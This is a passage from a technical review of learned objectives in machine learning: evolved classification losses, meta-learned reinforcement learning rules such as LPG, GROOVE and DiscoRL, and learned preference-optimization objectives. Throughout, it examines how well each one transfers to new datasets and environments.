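| Cars, EffNet fine-tuned | 91.73 | 91.50 | 91.64 | 91.66 | 91.64 |
| Flowers, EffNet fine-tuned | 97.19 | 97.32 | 97.31 | 97.42 | 97.29 |
| Caltech101, EffNet fine-tuned | 90.22 | 90.43 | 90.56 | 90.57 | 90.30 |

NeuroLoss1 was the most reliable of the three. It beat plain cross-entropy in nine of these ten tests and was the only one with a statistically significant gain in all four tests (30 runs each) on DavidNet, a small, fast network. Its gains there on CIFAR-10 were 0.2 to 0.3 points.

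The largest gain in the table is NeuroLoss3's 3.7 points when training from scratch on cars, and label smoothing alone achieves about half of that. After fine-tuning, no NeuroLoss is more than 0.15 points ahead of the better version of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 with SEResNeXt. The three losses can therefore safely replace cross-entropy in a fair range of settings, but their advantage is usually a few tenths of a point and almost vanishes when the network starts from trained weights.

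### Losses that collapse on CIFAR-100

A follow-up by the same researchers shows that an elimination protocol on one dataset does not guarantee such a result. *Evolving Loss Functions for Specific Image Augmentation Techniques* (Morgan and Hougen, 2024) reports five searches on CIFAR-10, each with a different augmentation. "Base" shifts and flips the images. Cutout also blanks out a patch, mixup blends two images and their labels, and RandAug applies random distortions from a list. The fifth search combined them all.

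Morgan and Hougen first trained a medium-sized network with each of 1,000 random losses under every augmentation. Over all 1,000 losses, the rank correlations between augmentations were around 0.7, largely because many losses were useless under all of them. Among the best 50, the correlations between the base augmentation and the others were only 0.04 to 0.21. They interpret this as evidence that a loss found with little augmentation may not suit heavier augmentation. Part of the drop could be noise, because the best losses differ little in quality. Training the network twice with each of these 50 losses under the base augmentation would show how closely the rankings agree when the augmentation stays the same.

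Each search ended with its own elimination rounds, the last three of which used a WideResNet with 36 million parameters trained for 300 epochs. This left three losses per search, 15 in all. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of them on that network. The letter in a loss's name stands for the augmentation used in its search (B for base, C for cutout, M for mixup, R for RandAug, A for all).

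| Loss | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-100, base | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.1 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| B1 | 94.3 | 21.9 | 16.4 |
| B2 | 94.4 | 54.8 | 49.3 |
| R1 | 94.1 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| M1 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 28.5 |
| M2 | 94.4 | 76.4 | 40.0 |
| C2 | 94.5 | 76.7 | 72.3 |
| A2 | 94.3 | 76.0 | 79.4 |

Results on CIFAR-10 with base augmentation do not show which losses will later fail. B1 is slightly better than cross-entropy in that setting but 54 points worse on CIFAR-100. The elimination rounds could not have revealed this failure because they varied the network and the training length but never the dataset.

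Morgan and Hougen do not explain the collapse, but one of the base losses, B0, is simple enough to analyse. It fell from 94.0% on CIFAR-10 to 59.7% on CIFAR-100. If p is the probability of the right class, B0 comes to

−(1 + eᵖ) / (2 + eᵖ)

and the wrong classes contribute almost a constant. This is nearly a straight line. Its slope stays between −0.11 and −0.125 for every p from 0 to 1, while the slope of cross-entropy is −1/p and so grows as p shrinks. The network adjusts the score behind p, which multiplies the slope by p(1 − p). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the right class's score at the start of training, when p is about 1/n. NeuroLoss3 is there for comparison.

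| Start of training | Cross-entropy | NeuroLoss3 | B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, p = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.0103 |
| 100 classes, p = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0011 |

B0's initial gradient is about nine times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, at the same learning rate. The WideResNet runs used gradient descent with momentum, which, unlike Adam, does not compensate for small gradients. NeuroLoss3 contains the logarithm of p, like cross-entropy, so its initial gradient hardly depends on the number of classes.

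Small gradients at the start of training can't be the whole explanation. M2's initial gradients also shrink about ninefold when the number of classes rises from ten to 100, yet M2 did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with base augmentation. It collapsed only under heavier augmentation, which makes the images harder to fit. Retraining B0 on CIFAR-100 at several higher learning rates would show how much of its failure comes from the small gradients.

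Morgan and Hougen recommend A2, which they name the inverse Bessel logarithm loss, and say it is better than cross-entropy in most of their experiments. On the two CIFAR datasets, however, A2 has higher mean accuracy than plain cross-entropy in only four of ten comparisons. Its best results came from fine-tuning on the car photographs, where A2 with label smoothing came first under all five augmentations. They chose A2 after seeing those results and then fine-tuned on flowers and Caltech101, where sometimes A2 and sometimes cross-entropy came first, both with label smoothing.

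### Searching on several tasks at once

A more direct way to find a loss that transfers is to score every candidate on several tasks. In 2021, Gao, Gouk and Hospedales, in *Searching for Robustness*, did this for training data with wrong labels. Their search maximises

E[ accuracy on clean validation data of network f, trained with L on noisy dataset D ]

where L is the candidate loss and the average E runs over a set of networks or a set of datasets. The candidates are fourth-degree polynomials with 12 coefficients, which an evolution strategy tunes. The polynomial treats each class separately and averages over classes, so it accepts any number of classes.

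The researchers ran two versions of the search. For each candidate loss, one version trained three small networks on MNIST, and the other trained a single four-layer network on MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and CIFAR-10. They deliberately corrupted the labels during the search, in some settings changing 80% of them at random and in others changing 40% to one particular similar class.

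They then tested the losses on larger networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and on datasets including CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST (clothing) and USPS (handwritten digits). Across eight combinations of dataset and network at 80% random noise, their losses had the best average rank among the robust losses compared. Two of those combinations used CIFAR-10, which was already part of the search over datasets. Average rank measures consistency, so a loss can rank first on average without a large lead on any combination.

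Hand-written losses also failed to transfer in this comparison. Generalised cross-entropy, a compromise between cross-entropy and a linear loss, reached 79.5% accuracy on USPS with ResNet-18, far above cross-entropy's 57.1%. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-11 it reached 1.0%, no better than guessing, while cross-entropy reached 4.3%. Researchers designed generalised cross-entropy to be robust to noisy labels, so hand-written losses, like new learned ones, need testing on datasets with many classes.

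Each extra task adds a training run for every candidate. Using three networks or three datasets triples the number of runs, and using three of each would multiply it by nine. Gao and colleagues found that this combination required too much computation, even with small networks. For comparison, EvoMAL's search on one task took 54 hours on one processor with ResNet-18 and 67 hours with WideResNet. The extra computation is needed only during the search, and training with the finished formula takes about as long as ordinary training.

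Averaging over tasks can also favor a loss that fails on one of them. If one candidate scores 90%, 90% and 30% on three tasks and another scores 69% on each, the search would select the first because its mean is higher, at 70%. A search for a reliable loss could instead score candidates by their worst result relative to cross-entropy.

### A loss trained without images

Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, try to avoid dependence on any dataset by searching for a loss without using one. This is possible because a classification loss takes only predicted probabilities and a label, which a computer can generate in any quantity. Their loss is a small neural network, and an evolution strategy trains it on generated predictions without training any classifiers.

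For each pair of made-up predictions, the search checks whether the loss is higher for the worse one, meaning the one with the lower probability for the right class. If ΔL is the loss of the worse prediction minus that of the better one, the search minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−ΔL))

The made-up predictions cover the whole range of probabilities, with extra weight on very confident predictions and near-ties between two classes. This is an advantage over a search on CIFAR-10, because the search can include every kind of input the loss could receive with ten classes.

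However, the score mostly measures whether a loss ranks pairs correctly. Any loss that falls steadily as p rises, such as cross-entropy or a straight line like B0, ranks every pair correctly, and the collapse of B0 shows that such losses can produce very different training results. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant above 1 also improves the score. A correctly ordered pair contributes 0.31 when ΔL = 1 and 0.00005 when ΔL = 10. The search therefore favours large losses, which act like a higher learning rate under the gradient descent that Meng and Pei used for their classifiers.

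The finished loss was tested only on CIFAR-10, with three sizes of ResNet. Replacing cross-entropy with the learned loss raised accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1% on ResNet-8, from 91.3% to 93.4% on ResNet-20, and from 92.5% to 93.9% on ResNet-32. Both losses used the same learning rate, so tuning the rate for cross-entropy might remove some of the gain.

A second version of the loss supports the concern about order. Meng and Pei trained it on the same made-up data by gradient descent and report that it also ranked predictions very consistently. But on ResNet-32 it reached 92.3%, slightly below cross-entropy, so a good score in the search did not ensure a good loss.

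The paper tests the loss on one dataset and one family of networks, though it calls the loss transferable. The loss network has 20 inputs (ten probabilities and ten label entries), so anyone who wants to use it on CIFAR-100 has to build and train a larger one. That training needs no images and should take little compute, but it would produce a different loss, and the results on CIFAR-10 would not apply to it.

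### How many tasks, and which

None of these studies varied the number of search tasks while keeping total compute fixed, so none measured how many tasks a search needs. Suppose a loss fails in one setting out of five, and the search tasks are a random sample of settings. A search on three tasks would miss the failure with probability 0.8³, or 51%. It would take 14 tasks to bring that probability below 5%, and few searches would have enough compute to train every candidate 14 times.

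Choosing tasks for their differences takes less compute. The losses that these studies moved to CIFAR-100 all came from searches on ten-class data, including the search by Gao and colleagues, which used three datasets with different images but ten classes each. For a loss like B0, which weakens as the number of classes grows, those three datasets amount to one task, and a single task with 100 classes would be more informative than several more sets of digits.

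A search can also leave the varied tasks until few candidates remain. One CIFAR-100 run for each of Morgan and Hougen's 15 finalists would have revealed B1's weakness using a small fraction of the search's compute. One extra dataset would not have been enough, because C2 did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with base augmentation but was among the losses that did poorly when they fine-tuned on cars. A useful set of late tasks would include many classes, a large network, heavy augmentation and a start from trained weights. Measuring the winner's advantage would then require further datasets.

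## Learned reinforcement learning objectives in new environments

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of images, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data by acting, so an objective that changes the policy also changes the data the policy learns from next. If the objective makes the policy settle on one action too early, the agent stops trying the others and never collects the data that would expose the mistake.

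In the standard form of DeepSea, a common test of exploration, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, and only one sequence of choices leads to the reward. A random policy finds it in one of every 4,096 (2¹²) episodes on average when the sequence has 12 steps, and in one of every 16,384 when it has 14. Until the agent finds the reward, the objective has to keep it exploring without any sign of success. If all the search environments gave rewards every few steps, the search never tested whether candidate objectives could do this.

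Environments also differ in how large the rewards are and how late they come. If one game gives 1 point for a success and another gives 200, updates proportional to the reward are 200 times as large in the second game. Most algorithms also multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%, so a discount factor that suits short games can give the final reward in a long game almost no weight.

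### The first searches

In an early search, Houthooft and colleagues (2018) used evolution strategies to find a loss network for simulated robots, and it transferred to similar robot tasks (*Evolved Policy Gradients*). MetaGenRL (Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) learned its objective on a few simulated robots, and that objective could also train robots in environments the search had not used. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out that both methods learned only how to update the policy and relied on a value function, a hand-designed estimate of the future reward from each situation.

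*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes et al., 2021) searched for loss functions in symbolic form, using classic control problems and small grid worlds. DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm, trains a network to predict the future reward of each action, and the agent then mostly picks the action with the highest prediction. Two losses that the search developed from DQN also worked well on other classic control and grid-world tasks and on Atari video games.

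### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh and colleagues' method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), learns what the agent should predict as well as how to update the policy. The agent's network outputs action probabilities and a vector y of 30 numbers, which has no meaning at the start. At each time step t, LPG receives

[ r, d, γ, π(a|s), y(s), y(s′) ]

where r is the reward, d marks the end of an episode, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and s and s′ are the current and next states. Its recurrent network reads a stretch of these inputs from the last step to the first, so it has already processed what followed an action when it reaches the action itself. For each step it outputs a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent's parameters θ then move in the direction

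∇ log π(a|s) · π̂ − α_y ∇ KL( y(s) ‖ ŷ )

The chosen action becomes more likely when π̂ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ. KL measures the difference between them, and α_y sets how strongly the term reduces it.

The agents updated their parameters every 20 steps, while most episodes in the search lasted between 20 and 2,000. A reward that arrives 500 steps after an action falls outside the steps LPG processes in that update, so only y(s′) can carry information about it back to the action. Update rules that made y predict future reward therefore had an advantage in the search. When Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true values from y, it succeeded for several discount factors, although LPG had used only one of them. A version of LPG that received an ordinary value function did much worse on the search environments.

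LPG never receives the observation or the list of actions, so it can train an agent on any game, but its inputs can still fall outside the range they had during the search. In the grid worlds used for the search, every object was worth 1 or −1, and the agent had 9 or 18 actions, so an untrained policy gave each action a probability of about 0.11 or 0.06. In an environment with three actions, that probability starts at about 0.33, and in one with large rewards, LPG receives values of r that never occurred in the search.

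The search used 15 small environments. Five were grid worlds with fixed objects, five were grid worlds with objects that moved between episodes, and five were chains in which the first action determined a reward at the end. Because each environment suited a different learning rate, a separate procedure tuned the learning rate and α_y for each one during the search. The finished rule has no such procedure, so users have to choose both settings by hand for every new environment.

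LPG beat A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the 15 search environments. Oh and colleagues then used LPG unchanged on Atari games, which are very different from grid worlds and where agents see the screen. Agents trained with LPG finished above human level on 14 games, but LPG did worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham, but learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge.

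The ranking of LPG and A2C thus reversed between the search environments and Atari. Oh and colleagues take this to mean that LPG specialises in certain kinds of problem. They also found that transfer to Atari improved with more search environments, and that the delayed-reward chains helped a lot. But they compared only three sets, which differed in both the number and kind of environments, so the comparison can't separate the effect of number from that of kind.

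### Choosing levels by regret

In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the number of training levels. They trained Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) on sets of randomly generated grid worlds, which varied in size, walls, objects and episode length. The same random process generated every level, so the sets differed only in how many levels they contained. Each learned rule then trained agents on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. More levels gave better results overall, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four games.

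The kind of level mattered more than the number of levels. Training on five levels that Oh and colleagues designed by hand to emphasize delayed rewards and randomness led to better transfer than training on 64 random levels. Most random grids are easy or uninteresting. A maze that requires substantial exploration needs an unusual arrangement of walls, which random placement seldom produces.

Jackson and colleagues automated the choice using regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent achieves. (The return is the total reward, usually discounted.) Since the best possible return is usually unknown, they replaced it with what a hand-designed algorithm achieves on the same level:

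algorithmic regret = final return with A2C − final return with the learned rule

Suppose the best possible return is 10 on each of two mazes. On the first, A2C and the learned rule both reach 2. On the second, A2C reaches 9 and the learned rule reaches 5. The learned rule's ordinary regret, measured against the best possible return, is 8 on the first maze and 5 on the second, so choosing the maze with the highest regret selects the one that neither algorithm can learn in the available time. Its algorithmic regret, measured against A2C's return, is 0 on the first and 4 on the second, so choosing by this measure selects the maze where the learned rule has a weakness that A2C does not share.

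The GROOVE method applies this during the search. When an agent finishes training on a level, GROOVE computes the level's regret and keeps the level in a buffer if the regret is high. New agents then train on levels from the buffer and on new random ones. As the learned rule improves on a level, that level's regret falls and other levels replace it in the buffer.

Before testing the full method, Jackson and colleagues ranked 10,000 unseen levels by their regret under a fully trained LPG and trained new rules on the ones with the highest regret. At every set size, these rules performed better on MinAtar than rules trained on the same number of random or handcrafted levels. The lead over random levels shrank as the sets grew, because larger sets had to include levels with lower regret.

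On Atari, GROOVE had the higher mean score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. On unseen grid worlds, the two did about equally well on their better half of levels, and GROOVE's advantage came from the worse half. LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on almost three times as many levels as GROOVE did. Gains on the worse levels are especially useful for reliability, but GROOVE still scored below the best hand-designed algorithms on Atari.

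Algorithmic regret also worked better than regret against the optimal policy on all four MinAtar games tested, even though the optimal policy uses information that A2C doesn't have. The two-maze example suggests why. It also shows a limit of the measure, which is zero wherever A2C fails too and so doesn't direct the search towards exploration problems that A2C can't solve. Jackson and colleagues add that they worked only with fast, simple environments, and their conclusions may not hold for complex ones.

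The reliability of a learned objective in new environments can depend on the search method as well as the training environments. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several search methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, testing the resulting algorithms in both the original environments and new ones. They found that language models can discover effective algorithms in few trials if the search starts from a good one.

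### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) kept the central idea of LPG and moved the search from grid worlds to full-scale games. In its method, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network takes the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss for both the policy and the predictions. As in LPG, some predictions have no preset meaning.

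*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes the parts of the released rule. The agent outputs action probabilities, a vector of 600 predictions with no predefined meaning, further predictions that depend on the action, and an ordinary estimate of future reward. The meta-network contains two recurrent networks. One processes stretches of experience, as LPG does. The other carries memory across updates throughout an agent's training, so the rule can treat the same experience differently early and late in training. Unlike the progress-aware objectives described earlier, the rule does not need the planned training length as an input.

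During the search, many agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment and all under the same meta-network. The search improved the meta-network by differentiating through the agents' updates. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that agents in the original search trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. The search therefore included training runs as long as those in the published Atari evaluation.

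There are two main versions of the finished rule:

| Rule | Environments used in the search | Environments held out |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 has 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a long, varied dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. In each test, the rule stayed fixed and a new agent learned the game from scratch.

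Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beats or matches the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. Both rules were meta-trained on Atari, and Disco103 was also meta-trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30, so those scores show that the search can produce a very strong rule for environments it has used. Disco57's results on the other five benchmarks are better evidence of transfer, because those environments have very different observations and actions. Oh and colleagues also report that DiscoRL still works with larger agents and more data than the search used.

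This result is stronger than LPG's, because DiscoRL competes with the best hand-designed methods on games outside its search, while LPG reached non-trivial scores on Atari but scored below A2C. DiscoRL's undefined predictions carried information about important events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be, so the search found something to predict beyond ordinary value.

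Oh and colleagues report that the rule improved with more environments, more diverse and complex ones, and more total experience. Disco103 used 46 more environments than Disco57, but these were also harder and of new kinds, so comparing the two doesn't show how much another 46 Atari-like games would have helped. Jackson and colleagues' grid-world experiments suggest that the kind of environment accounts for a good part of the gain.

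Few groups could repeat the search, which used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. GROOVE, by contrast, trains in three hours on one graphics processor. According to Gaspard, the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34 billion in total. But Oh and colleagues released Disco103, so anyone can test the finished rule with much less computation.

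### Independent tests of Disco103

Luo tested Disco103 on small, controlled tasks, mostly versions of Catch, in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. In one experiment, Luo multiplied every reward by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000, and Disco103 achieved at least 80% of the possible score across the whole range. When Luo reset the meta-network's long-term memory to zero after every update, Disco103 worked well only with multipliers of 1 and above, so it uses its memory of the run to adapt to small rewards. A2C scored almost nothing with a multiplier of 1,000 until Luo normalised the rewards.

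Reward scale therefore seems to be a smaller problem for Disco103 than one might expect for a learned rule. On a longer version of Catch, however, the range covered only a factor of 1,000.

The learning rate still mattered. On a larger version of Catch, the final score was 0.974 with a rate of 0.01 and 0.995 with a rate of 0.0003. Training came close to its final score after about 133,000 interactions at the higher rate, but took about 500,000 at the lower one. A short trial would therefore favour the higher rate, which is another case of short-horizon bias.

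Disco103 was weaker at exploration. Luo gave each agent 12,000 episodes in DeepSea with 12 steps. Disco103 found the reward in 11 of 15 runs, and A2C found it in all 15. By the calculation at the start of this section, a purely random policy should find it in about 95% of runs, or 14 of 15. Disco103 may therefore have explored less well than a random policy, although 15 runs is a small sample. The standard version of DeepSea gives a small penalty for each move towards the reward, which could lead a fast learner away from it. At the end of training, Disco103 succeeded in 52% of episodes and A2C in 89%.

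In another of Luo's experiments, the comparison between Disco103 and DQN depended on how the DQN baseline was set up. Luo reversed the effects of the actions halfway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN when DQN learned from a store of 100,000 past steps, most of them from before the change, and Disco103 used a much smaller store. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the change.

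Luo also ran 30 agents on the full Atari version of Pong, and all of them kept losing almost every point, even though Pong was one of the 57 Atari games used in the search for the rule. After a million interactions, the first layer of the agent's network output only zeros on a set of test screens. Such a network gives the policy no information about the screen, whatever the objective. The cause may be the agent's network or optimiser, and Luo does not judge the rule by this result.

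Gaspard's comparison supports the same conclusion. He trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six tasks, using 4 million steps and five runs per task. Two tasks are control problems, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) and LunarLander. The other four are Atari games, where the agents received the 128 numbers in the console's memory instead of the screen. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better. "Untrained rule" is a meta-network with random weights, and GREMLIN is Gaspard's own learned rule.

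| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 came first on Qbert and Seaquest and lost to DQN on the other four tasks. Its lead on Seaquest is well within the variation between runs. On Breakout, Disco103 did hardly better than the untrained rule, even though Breakout was among the games used to discover Disco103. However, the observations, the agent's network and the training length all differed from those used in discovery.

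The comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage in some ways. The original Atari evaluation used a large image network and 200 million steps. All the learned rules also used the same learning rate on every task, and their agents sampled actions from their policies, while DQN always took its best action. On Qbert, Disco103's mean return rose from 327 to 874 between 500,000 and 4 million steps, so longer training might change the rankings on other games too. The results don't contradict the *Nature* paper, but they show that the rule can lose its advantage with a small compute budget.

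*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same policy network, optimiser and learning rate (0.0003) for its discovered rules and for two hand-designed algorithms, PPO and SAC. Using the same network rules out network size as an explanation for any difference between them, but a single shared learning rate can still favour one rule over another, as it can with classification losses.

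### A rule learned on random games

GREMLIN tests how well DiscoRL's procedure works without human-designed games. Gaspard built each game from random neural networks. One network computes the next state from the current state and the action. A second determines a preferred action in each state, and the agent loses half a point for taking any other. A third scores the resulting state between −1 and 1, and the game adds half of this score to the reward. Every episode lasts 128 steps.

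Many random games are trivial, so Gaspard kept only those where a variant of DQN beat both the best constant action and the best repeating pattern of actions. He chose 16 and trained a new meta-network on them for 225 million steps.

On the 16 games, the finished rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between a random policy and DQN, depending on the group of games. On four held-out games from the same generator, it closed 96%. But on the six human-designed tasks in the table, it closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. Results on the held-out games alone would have suggested almost no loss in transfer, because those games shared their reward structure, episode length and number of actions with the search games.

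Results also varied widely between runs. On Space Invaders, three agents trained with GREMLIN scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's mean of 297, and two scored 19 and 34, below the untrained rule, so the mean of 178 is far from every agent's score. Gaspard ran the search only once, so nobody knows how much another search on the same games would differ. The gap to DQN could come from too little training, too narrow a range of games, or both.

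### A theoretical bound on the loss in transfer

Theory can in principle bound how much performance a rule loses in new environments. Liu (2026) proves such a bound in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* for out-of-distribution (OOD) environments, which come from a different source than the training ones. The loss is the average return on the n training environments minus the expected return on new ones.

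The bound assumes that the training environments are independent draws from one distribution, that they have finitely many states and actions, and that episodes have a fixed maximum length. Each reward must lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor γ the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). As a share of this maximum, the loss in transfer is at most

√(2D) + √(2I_rule / n) + √(2I_agent)

D is the KL divergence between the distributions of training and new environments. It is zero when the two are the same and grows as they differ more. I_rule is the information that the learned rule contains about the particular environments drawn for the search, so it is large for a rule that has memorised them. I_agent is the average information that a trained agent's parameters contain about its own environment, beyond what the rule contains. Information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

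A bound of 1 or more is uninformative because the loss can't exceed the maximum return. Each term must therefore stay well below 1, which is very hard to achieve. For example, if an agent's parameters reveal only which of two equally likely games it learned to play, I_agent is 0.69 and the last term is 1.18. Any agent that has learned something useful about its particular game is likely to exceed the limit.

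The middle term shrinks as n grows. With 103 environments, it stays below 1 as long as the rule contains less than about 74 bits of information about which environments the search used. A network with thousands of weights could hold far more, but nobody has measured how much Disco103 holds. Short formulas have an advantage because eight 32-bit coefficients can hold at most 256 bits.

Liu also shows that D is at most the divergence between the starting states, plus the number of steps in an episode times the largest divergence in the transitions and rewards at any one state and action. If two environments differ only in their transitions, the divergence at each step might be at most 0.001, which is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the upper limit on D is then 1, and at that limit the first term is 1.41.

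If the training environments can produce an event that is impossible in the new ones, D is infinite. This happens when a search uses grid worlds and the new environments are Atari games, so the bound can't explain LPG's success on Atari. Liu's second result covers new tasks that are a subset of the training tasks, so it doesn't apply to unseen games.

The bound therefore can't be used to certify a rule, but it does explain in general terms why long episodes magnify small differences and why the choice of training tasks matters. Liu's second result shows that adding many tasks unrelated to the target can make the bound worse, because the related tasks become a smaller share of the total. A worse bound doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, and extra random levels did help in Jackson and colleagues' experiments. Still, five well-chosen levels worked better than 64 random ones in those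 experiments, which fits Liu's point about related tasks.

GROOVE also violates the independence assumption, because it picks each new level according to how the rule did on earlier ones. Likewise, people chose the games for DiscoRL rather than drawing them at random from a known distribution. For these rules, the most direct evidence about a new environment still comes from training runs there, compared with those of a hand-designed algorithm given the same tuning budget.

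## Preference objectives under different data quality and on language models

DPO-style preference training learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model cannot collect better data when some comparisons are wrong or both answers in a pair are poor. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025) studied how hand-written and learned objectives perform on such data. They tested the objectives first on a simulated robot, where they could corrupt the data by known amounts, and then on language models. An earlier version of the study appeared as *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization* (2024).

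### A robot that has to stop using one leg

An agent trained to make Ant, a four-legged robot, run forward earns a reward of about 6000. The Three-legged-ant task penalizes use of the fourth leg heavily, and the same agent earns only 1700 on it. A second agent, trained directly on the new task, earns 3900. Preference training starts from the first agent and has to reach the second agent's level using comparisons alone. This resembles the usual situation with language models, where a capable model has to change its style without losing its abilities.

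The data consist of 1,280 pairs of 1,000-step recordings, and both recordings in a pair begin from the same state. A simulated judge picks each winner at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which favors the recording that earned more reward. In the base dataset, one recording in each pair comes from the original agent and the other from the target agent. The noisy datasets are the same except that each label is flipped with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. In the mixed-quality dataset, each recording comes from either agent at random, so about a quarter of the pairs come entirely from the original agent and another quarter entirely from the target agent.

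### Objectives built from mirror maps

DPO compares logarithms of probabilities because of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. That penalty is the KL divergence, and the logarithm follows from it. Alfano and colleagues allow other penalties, each defined by a convex function h called a mirror map. For a single probability that moves from y to x, the penalty is

D(x, y) = h(x) − h(y) − h′(y)(x − y)

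which is the height of h at x above the tangent line drawn at y. With h(x) = x log x, adding this up over all outcomes gives the KL divergence, and h(x) = x² gives the squared distance. Under the squared distance, moving a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 costs as much as moving one from 0.50 to 0.51. Under the KL divergence, the first move costs about 39 times as much. The mirror map therefore decides which changes to the model are expensive.

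Repeating DPO's derivation with a general mirror map puts another increasing function where DPO has the logarithm. The version that needs no reference model maximises

u₁(π(chosen)) + λ · g( u₂(π(chosen)) − u₂(π(rejected)) )

The first term rewards imitating the chosen recording, and the second rewards scoring it above the rejected one. The weight λ balances the two. If u₁ is the logarithm, u₂ is β times the logarithm, g is log σ and λ is 1, the result is CPO, a hand-written objective. ORPO, also hand-written, uses the log odds for u₂.

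The search replaces u₁ and u₂ with small neural networks whose weights are restricted so that both functions always increase. Some searches kept g fixed at log σ, and others learned it too. Because all the functions increase, every objective in the family rewards making the chosen recording more likely and the rejected one less likely. This rules out a barrier like the one in DiscoPOP's curve.

The search used an evolution strategy. At each step it tried 256 slightly different sets of network weights, trained an agent under each for 12 passes through the data, and measured the agents' true reward in the simulator. The search for the Three-legged-ant task took 256 steps, so it trained 65,536 agents.

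### Scores across the datasets

Alfano and colleagues ran separate searches on different datasets, then tested each objective on all of them. The table gives mean rewards over 25 trained agents for some of the objectives. "Imitation only" maximises the log-probability of the chosen recording and ignores the rejected one. SimPO applies a logistic loss to the difference in log-probability per step, minus a fixed margin, and has no imitation term or reference model.

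| Objective | Base | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3287 | 2344 | 2733 | 2345 | 2049 |
| DPO | 3528 | 2766 | 3082 | 2530 | 1519 |
| CPO | 3450 | 2322 | 2967 | 2427 | 2000 |
| SimPO | 3683 | 3117 | 2314 | 118 | −3828 |
| Found on mixed quality, g fixed | 3206 | 3153 | 1319 | −1625 | −3967 |
| Found on mixed quality, g learned | 3560 | 3627 | 3371 | 3230 | 2681 |
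| Found on 10% flipped, g fixed | 3789 | 3210 | 3813 | 3280 | 3279 |
| Found on 10% flipped, g learned | 3861 | 3075 | 3724 | 2845 | 1771 |
| Found on 30% flipped, g learned | 3931 | 3244 | 3834 | 3735 | 3417 |

The objective found on mixed-quality data with a fixed g failed outside its discovery setting. It scored 3153 on the data it was found on and −3967 with 30% of labels flipped. The robot, the two agents and the number of pairs were the same in both cases, and only the labels and the way recordings were paired differed. By contrast, the last objective in the table scored between 3244 and 3931 on all five datasets.

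Hand-written objectives can be fragile too, since SimPO's performance fell just as far. SimPO was the best hand-written objective on both the base and the mixed-quality data, so anyone choosing among the hand-written objectives by those scores would have picked the one whose performance collapsed.

The comparison favored the hand-written objectives in one respect, because their hyperparameters were tuned for each dataset while the learned objectives kept the same settings throughout.

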